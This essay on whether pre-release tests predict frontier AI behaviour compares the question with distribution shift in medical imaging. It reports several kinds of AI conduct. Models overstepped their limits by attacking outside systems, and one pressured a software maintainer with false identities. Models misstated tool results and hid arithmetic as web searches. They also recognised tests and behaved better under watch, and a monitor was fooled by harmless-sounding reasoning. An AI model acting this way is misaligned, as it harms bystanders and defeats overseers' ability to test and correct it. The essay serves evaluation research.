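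The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence, because the researchers registered them before looking at the results. The first set dates from March 2026, before the release. The researchers then improved the method and registered a second set in April. The main analysis uses this second set, which was made without knowledge of the outcome but not entirely before release. After seeing the outcome, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting these made deployment simulation look worse by comparison, which is some reassurance given that OpenAI was assessing its own models.

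### Forecasts and actual rates

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

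Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. None of the prompts in that category drew a bad answer from any model, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Simulation did better in these data, but the cases are few, and much of its advantage arose because the prompt test was too small or too easy to detect a rare behaviour. Across all 20 categories, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, simulation correctly predicted 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

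Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what the model's reasoning suggests is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
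| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Researchers used simulation to predict that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Fifteen of their 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were all too low, so a developer who relied on them would have been too optimistic. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but behaves as though it had searched the web, and which was 21 times as frequent as forecast.

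Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that distinguishes the common kinds from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates was about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

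The formal comparison led to the same conclusion. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and the grader then finds it in K of N replies, the forecast's penalty is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is lowest when p equals K/N. Simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was not significantly lower (p = 0.66). Simulation gave the closer estimate in eight of the 11 categories where the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it had changed less. This is unsurprising, because a forecast of no change is already close when the rate changes little.

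The overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because errors in predicting them are penalised most. Excluding invented facts would put simulation ahead of assuming no change from the previous model, while excluding misstated tool results, its greatest success, would put it much further behind. One release is too little evidence to tell whether simulation is better than that assumption. But a developer already has the previous model's rates, so a new method has to improve on them to be worth using.

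### The environment and the conversations

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model will work. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits into two parts:

forecast / actual = (rate in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations / rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations) × (rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations / actual)

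The model is the same throughout. In the first ratio on the right, only the source of the conversations differs, so it measures the effect of a change in what users ask. The second compares the replay with the real service, using conversations from the same release. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

Differences between the replay environment and the real service caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so these differences must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what users get, and they have since corrected this. The software upgrade to Grampian's mammography machines caused a similar mismatch.

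This is partly encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the correction came after the forecasts in the study, and only forecasts for later models can show how much it helps. Tools are also a harder problem than ordinary text, because a model's next step may depend on what a website returns or which files exist, and a saved conversation doesn't contain all of that. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

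Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could be given the results from the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

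When GPT-5.4 was rerun on its own past coding sessions, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original sessions. This is good evidence that a test environment can be made realistic, although the researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete code. It is weaker evidence that tests can forecast a new model's behaviour, because neither the model nor the users had changed.

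What users ask also varies over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release, so not all of this variation comes from users. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is right for the first fortnight can be wrong a month later. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a long historical sample.

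### Who is missing from the replay

The main study covers only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding agent, and the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products. These exclusions remove many of the settings in which a model can take actions as well as answer questions. As with a new camera, a forecast based on ordinary chats puts no upper limit on the failure rate in kinds of use missing from those chats.

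The replay also stops after one reply. The user's words are real, unlike those of Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, but the replay can't show whether the user would have understood the reply or acted on it. The researchers found that using several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early trials, but they were forecasting how the model would behave, not what would happen to the user.

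The accuracy of both rates depends on the grader. If the grader misses a subtle form of deception before and after release, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are far too low. Lesions that everyone missed had the same effect in the Zambian cervical study. The grader could read the model's written reasoning, which often reveals an intention to deceive, but future models may reveal less in theirs.

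Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations and usually can't see the model's full reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, where guessing would give 50%. These forecasts are useful for a rough outside check but too inaccurate to settle a close decision. They may also work less well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

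### Rare and new behaviours

Within the range that Williams and colleagues could measure, rare behaviours were not clearly harder to forecast than common ones. Forecasts were within a factor of two for four of the five behaviours with fewer than ten cases per 100,000 replies, and for four of the five with more than 100. But even the rarest, at 2.2 per 100,000, would occur about 15 times in 700,000 replies. A developer may be most concerned about much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

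The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers calculate that it would have found any that occurred in at least about 0.003% of them, or one in 35,000, which would be 20 cases on average. This assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. If it could reliably detect a behaviour that appeared only once, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004% on the rate of any one behaviour.

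The evidence that the audit can find new behaviours comes from one example. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have detected it in a simulation before that release. But the simulation underestimated the frequency of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 more than that of any other behaviour. An audit's success at discovering a kind of misbehaviour before release is weak evidence that it can forecast how often that misbehaviour will occur, and vice versa.

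Forecasts are therefore best supported for behaviours that occur often enough to count, in ordinary chats, when one model replaces a similar one. Even there, the most common behaviour in the table occurred 2.5 times as often as forecast. Forecasts of behaviour that depends on tools have been both very accurate and very inaccurate, and their reliability will stay unclear until developers publish results with the improved replay. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a new model can control a laboratory robot, old chats contain no requests to use one. Developers have to construct such cases themselves, and models identify constructed cases as tests far more often than replayed conversations.

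## Models that recognise tests, and incidents that tests did not foresee

A retinal classifier gives a photograph the same score in a trial as in a clinic, because the score depends only on the image. A language model's answer depends on its whole input, which in a constructed test often includes signs of staging, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or a message that no real user would write. A model that has learned about AI tests during training can infer from these signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines a test if the model behaves differently as a result.

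In distribution-shift terms, looking like a test is a feature that many constructed cases have and very few real ones do. A model that behaves well only when this feature is present is relying on something like a shortcut. If a model recognises every test, the cases it treats as real never occur in testing. W, the largest factor by which any type of case is more common in use than in testing, is then infinite, and even a million clean runs put no upper bound on how often the model fails with real users.

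Suppose instead that a model recognises 99% of tests and passes all 3,000. Only about 30 of those runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so by the rule of three its failure rate in such cases could be as high as 10%, not 0.1%. To calculate this limit, the tester needs to know what share of the tests the model recognised, but not which ones, since none failed. The unrecognised tests must also resemble real use in other respects. Running ten times as many tests would lower the limit to 1%, as would making the same 3,000 realistic enough that the model recognised only 90% of them.

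Doctors in medical imaging studies can have a weaker version of this problem. Radiologists reading old mammograms for a study know that no patient is waiting for the result and may guess that extra cancers have been added, so they may flag more or fewer films than they would at work. That can distort a comparison between doctors and a program, but it doesn't change the program's answers.

### How testers measure recognition

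In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two methods to measure whether models recognised tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company. The tasks concerned AI safety, and each offered chances to sabotage the work by doing it badly. Another language model ran the test through a tool called Petri, playing the human users and making up the results of the assistant's commands.

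The simpler measure is how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a written reasoning step and 17.1% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but this result is not very informative because the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning.

Counting how often models mention being tested misses suspicion that they don't write down. It can also overstate suspicion, because models often raised the possibility of a test and then carried on as if the situation were real. In Petri, the language model running the test can rewind the conversation and try something else when a model voices suspicion, so the final version contains fewer such remarks than the discarded versions.

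The other measure is whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues showed models a pair of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. They also asked models at the end of a session whether the session had been a test. These questions direct the model's attention to clues it might otherwise ignore. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while it was working.

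Unprompted mentions therefore give a lower bound on recognition, and prompted sorting probably gives something close to an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart. In a later study of the same type of test, GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being tested, yet it picked out the staged transcript in about 99% of pairs. Some of that gap may come from reasoning the researchers couldn't see. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring recognition in openly available models and found that the results were barely correlated, so a low score on one measure is poor evidence about the others.

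### Signs in the setting and signs in the task

A model might recognise a test because the simulated surroundings look fake or because the task itself is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in their simulated environment. They asked models to tell the reruns from the original sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the surroundings provided very little evidence of a test when the task was ordinary.

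The sabotage tests were much easier to recognise in the same environment. Models often pointed out that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. This may be unavoidable, since developers want to test dangerous situations before any model meets them in practice. But if the same high-stakes task arose in real use, the model would probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide.

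Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged all of those to be false alarms. This is some evidence that the models weren't inclined to sabotage such work, but it doesn't rule out a model that does so only when it is confident that nobody is checking.

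### More realistic tests

Replaying real conversations is one way to make models less likely to recognise a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make constructed tests more convincing.

Their main method, critique refinement, uses the tested model to identify what looks fake. At each step, the language model that runs the test writes four possible next actions. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the test-running model revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts are compared in pairs, and the winner becomes the next step of the test.

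The researchers then asked the tested model to compare each finished test transcript with a real one. The table shows how often it rated the test transcript as more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so half the time.

| Model tested | Ordinary test | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
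| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Every model still identified the test in at least 74% of pairs. The real transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, so a model could also have told some pairs apart by subject.

The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code instead of an imitation. On coding tests, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four models reached only 2% or 3%. Combining the two methods worked best for every model and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%.

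Ahlqvist and colleagues also started tests from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that an unusual task would not give the test away, and compared each result with the original session. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the test in more than 80% of pairs. Souly and colleagues had found that older models performed close to chance on a similar comparison. Progress between generations of models may explain the difference, though the transcripts and questions also differed. If newer models are better at recognising tests, testers will have to keep improving their simulations just to maintain the same level of realism.

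Making a test more realistic can also make it measure the wrong thing. The more often the test-runner revised its actions to look natural, the further the test drifted from the situation its designers had specified. The drift was largest for GPT-5.5, mainly because its criticisms rarely mentioned the purpose of the test.

### Whether recognition makes models safer

Several kinds of evidence indicate that models often behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Upstox reports that Anthropic found this suspicion had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think the effect had kept it from finding important problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison across models in which stated awareness of being tested often accompanied safer behaviour.

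Such a correlation may not mean that recognising a test changes behaviour, because a crude trap could make a model both remark on the test and refuse the bait. Experiments that change awareness directly are more informative. In work that the same paper cites, adding test-aware remarks to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. Researchers can also adjust the internal activity that represents "this is a test", a technique called steering. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a model with 32 billion parameters could double or triple its mentions of testing or almost eliminate them, while random adjustments had no such effect. But the effect of test recognition on safety-related behaviour has varied between models in size and direction.

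Making tests more realistic has had mixed effects too. With critique refinement, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to the content of the tests. The realistic versions hid harmful requests inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 complied with these more often. They also removed the extreme situations in which GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked. A change in score after a test becomes more realistic therefore doesn't isolate the effect of models recognising that they are being tested. In other work they cite, more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents to nearly zero, which would mean that the cruder tests had made the agents look more dangerous than they were.

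Recognising tests can also make a model more dangerous, if it treats real people and computers as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then recreated one incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake.

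A developer can't conclude from this that the models would have held back if they had thought everything was real. When Anthropic edited the record of Mythos 5's original incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse for continuing the task.

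### The July 2026 incident

Another incident involving Mythos 5 occurred during AISI's own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the model acted on the live internet against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

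AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

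As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its behaviour hardly changed. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

When asked, six of the seven models in the main comparison said that attacking would harm real people, yet they often continued when they resumed the task. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in this experiment. A developer who had tested these models only by asking them what was right would have predicted their behaviour badly, much as medical exam questions failed to predict how well chatbots would help real people.

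The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm real people, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action. The models also started from a summary of Mythos 5's work, with its attack already in progress, so the test measured whether they would continue an attack rather than devise one. Preparing for the attack counted as continuing it.

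The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it correctly identified the setting as simulated too often for them to trust the results. A model's behaviour towards victims it recognises as imaginary gives little evidence of how it would treat real ones.

### Too few attacks, or too much suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 different simulated exercises to see how often they would start such an attack themselves. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted it.

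Anthropic's later models did better than Mythos 5, and some of that improvement may be real. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and identified the exercise as a test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later models were much more likely to do both, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

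GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs, but the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm an attack would do. If those obstacles prevented the attacks, the result may not hold in a setting where an attack is easier. A failure rate of zero doesn't show whether a model was unwilling to attack or just unable to.

GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of these runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% could therefore be higher than its rate in a real setting. Testers can't just discard such runs, because models also claim to be in a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal coding traffic. They also found that Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for this claim. It often treated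 a file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was fictional, although many human programmers keep such files. They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation simulated.

### Possible failures and their frequency

Anthropic's tests before release had not prepared it for its own four incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its tests lacked this type of case, just as a classifier's test set may lack images from a particular camera. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, which should reveal this failure in later models but may not reveal other unfamiliar failures.

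Less serious failures have appeared in a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
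- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it makes evaluators more dependent on simulated websites, which a model may recognise as simulated.

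One confirmed incident shows that a failure is possible under the conditions in which it happened. It refutes any claim that a model never fails in that way, however many tests the model has passed. But as with hospitals' incident reports, it can't show how often the failure occurs. That would require counting the opportunities for failure and the failures that nobody noticed.

Neither number is easy to get. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is one run in about 69 million, but most of those records probably offered no opportunity for a similar attack. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the incidents. Automated monitoring can also miss incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors, tested on the record of Mythos 5's incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions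 because the model's written reasoning presented them as harmless. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Even with a known number of opportunities, the rate for one model depends heavily on the situation, as the results for Mythos 5 show.

| Setting | Runs in which Mythos 5 took the harmful or forbidden action |
|---|---|
| AISI's exercise with live internet access | 21% (9 of 43) |
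| AISI's 100 simulated exercises | 60% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution | 82% |
| Anthropic's simplified simulation of an incident at OpenAI | 0% |

The actions counted differ somewhat between settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The figure of nine in 43, from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), is also imprecise. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one model left public messages and accounts that models in later runs found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing.

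## Does the inference from medical imaging to frontier models hold?

People who cite medical imaging as a warning about frontier models are relying on an argument with several steps, and each can be tested separately:

1. Diagnostic systems with strong test results have often done worse in new settings.
2. The causes are general and not peculiar to images.
3. Frontier models meet a wider and faster-changing range of settings than diagnostic systems do.
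4. So good pre-deployment results alone do not warrant trust in a frontier model in those settings.

The argument doesn't show that any model is unsafe. Nor does it show that developers should stop testing, since a failed test can be good evidence of danger even where a pass is weak evidence of safety. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, says that OpenAI held back its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

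### Are the published failures typical?

In Yu and colleagues' review, 42 of the 86 programs lost at least 0.05 in AUC on outside data. One objection to the first premise is that published failures are a selected sample, so the true share could be lower. For it to be as low as 10%, there would have to be about 334 unpublished programs without such a loss, or nearly four for every published one. Even 10% would worry a hospital that couldn't tell in advance whether its own program was affected.

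The record supports the claim that medical imaging models often fail under distribution shift, but not that they usually fail badly. The retinal classifier largely kept its accuracy in Thailand, and AI-supported mammography did well in Sweden.

### Do the causes carry over?

Some causes of failure are specific to imaging, such as lens blur and differences in staining. But the mathematical limits on what a test can prove apply to any kind of input, and shortcuts and underspecification have appeared in text as well as in images. Models that use hospital records have also failed after testing well. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the program seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases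 and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

A better objection is that frontier models train on far more varied data than any diagnostic classifier. The cervical classifier's training data included no pictures from the new phone. A model trained on much of the public internet has had training data in most widely spoken languages and on most subjects, so fewer requests are unlike anything in its training. Some evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues found that models that scored better on familiar data usually scored better on unfamiliar data too. In the Hausa study, performance dropped much less for the one frontier model than for the small ones, though this result rests on very few answers. For ordinary questions, it is reasonable to expect a frontier model's performance to drop less in a new setting than a typical image classifier's would.

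However, broad training doesn't replace broad testing, because the W bound doesn't depend on the training data. Varied training may be a good reason to expect a model to handle requests that the tests left out, but it doesn't make the test results more informative about those requests.

A model's abilities can also transfer to a new setting when its good conduct does not, so a model that works well in more settings can do more harm across them. Mythos 5's attack on a public software project took skill, whereas a classifier that misreads images from an unfamiliar camera is failing at its task.

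Pre-deployment tests may also favour the tasks that models do best. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. If this is right, benchmarks made of checkable tasks will overstate how well models do other work. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-deployment tests don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus among governments and experts that this gap exists.

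### Is the frontier case harder?

A diagnostic device has an intended use, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of adults with diabetes. A frontier model's developer can forbid some uses but can't list all the others. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI. Without a list of uses and their frequencies, nobody can calculate W.

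Many requests also have no agreed correct answer. Two careful graders may read the same model replies to people seeking advice about a divorce, disagree about which ones are flattering, and report different failure rates.

The worst harms from frontier models are rarer and much larger than those from medical imaging. A retinal classifier that misses a case harms one patient, and a screening programme can decide how many misses it will accept. A model that helps someone build a weapon could harm thousands, so the acceptable rate is far lower. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in 10 million runs, testers would need about 30 million independent runs without a failure, even without distribution shift.

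Some users of frontier models also look for failures on purpose, which people don't do with retinal cameras. Suppose a certain wording gets past a model's safeguards and occurs in one of every million ordinary requests. Testers who sample ordinary requests will probably never see it. If someone publishes the wording and it becomes one in every thousand requests, W for that type of request is 1,000. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Unlike an X-ray program, a frontier model may also detect that it is being tested.

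These difficulties don't affect every use equally. A company that uses a model only to summarise its own invoices has a narrow task, checkable answers and few attackers. For that company, evaluating a frontier model may be easier than evaluating a medical imaging model.

### Correcting or withdrawing a model

One advantage of language models is that people can correct them in plain words, which isn't possible with an image classifier, such as a cervical classifier given images from a new phone. In the simulation of Mythos 5's attack, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs by default, but in only three when it was explicitly told not to attack.

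But three in 25 is still a high rate for a forbidden attack. An instruction also helps only if someone has foreseen the failure or notices it in time. Ordinary users may not notice, since participants in Bean and colleagues' study had trouble telling the chatbots' right suggestions from wrong ones.

Another strong point in favour of frontier models is that developers can see almost immediately how people use them, and can withdraw them if something goes wrong. OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real conversations in the same year it released the model, whereas a large published analysis of how authorised eye-disease programs were used took about seven years to appear.

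Withdrawal has limits, though. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall these models, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody is monitoring them. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm it has already done, and some harm happens before there is any public release to reverse. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents working in a supposedly secure internal environment.

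The conclusion holds despite these objections, but it depends less on the analogy with medicine than it first appears. The mathematics shows that a clean test gives no bound for the kinds of case it left out. Frontier models also have their own record of surprises, including OpenAI's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. Medical imaging adds a longer record of how often unchecked assumptions have turned out to be false, often with reliable diagnoses to settle who was right. That record can't be used to estimate how much performance a frontier model would lose, so a fall of 0.05 or 0.10 in AUC is not a forecast for a chatbot.

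### Stating the assumptions

Governments have to decide before this uncertainty is resolved. Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

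Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers should have to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and defend them. To test for a dangerous ability, developers usually think of ways a model could do harm and design simpler tasks that stand in for each one. If the model fails the simpler tasks, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. This inference is sound only if three things are true:

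- The testers have considered every important route to harm.
- A model that fails the simpler task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The testers have drawn out the best performance the model is capable of.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Experts can work out what human attackers would try, and testers can use versions of the model without safety training, which the public can't get. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on a test.

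Forecasts about future models require still more assumptions. Developers who plan to stop at a warning sign assume that it will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for them to act. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting whether the sign will appear first, or how far in advance.

Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed danger or if the developer couldn't justify the assumptions. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". This rule is attractive because a developer who cited passed tests as proof of safety would have to explain why passing them shows that the system is safe.

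Barnett and Thiergart believe many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so a strict regulator would have to stop much of frontier development. Some supporters would welcome that, but they would need to argue for a halt on its merits, since better reporting of tests could not prevent one.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule. The evidence a regulator demands would depend on how severe the errors could be, whether they could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. The developer would supply evidence about the model's abilities and known limits, and whoever deploys the model would have to show that this evidence applies locally. Hospitals and manufacturers divide the work in much the same way when hospitals validate tools locally.

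### Approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, wants regulators to approve AI models as they approve medicines (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In remarks quoted by IT之家, he said a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which costs around a billion dollars. He thinks AI should face at least that much scrutiny.

Hinton compares frontier models to drugs, which usually need trials in patients. Lunde's search showed that most AI medical devices never faced that standard, so anyone who proposes FDA-style approval for frontier models has to say which FDA standard they mean.

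The best argument for approval is that developers know much more about their models than anyone else, and approval gives them a reason to share that knowledge. *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that frontier developers all build models in similar stages, which would give a regulator natural points to check them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible last check, in which a regulator would review independent test results before a potentially high-risk model's release. If the results didn't show acceptable safety, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

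Approval could also come in stages. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four steps for clinical AI: tests of each component, silent deployment, a prospective study in which clinicians keep control, and monitoring with suspension triggers that the hospital sets in advance. Success in silent deployment would not by itself justify using the system on patients. For a frontier model, replayed conversations could replace silent deployment, and a limited release could replace the prospective study.

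An approved drug remains the same molecule, but AI companies release new versions of frontier models and their customers rewrite the models' instructions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore treats validation as continuous rather than as a one-time check. Approval for one exact version would expire quickly, and extending it to later versions would mean relying on tests of a different system.

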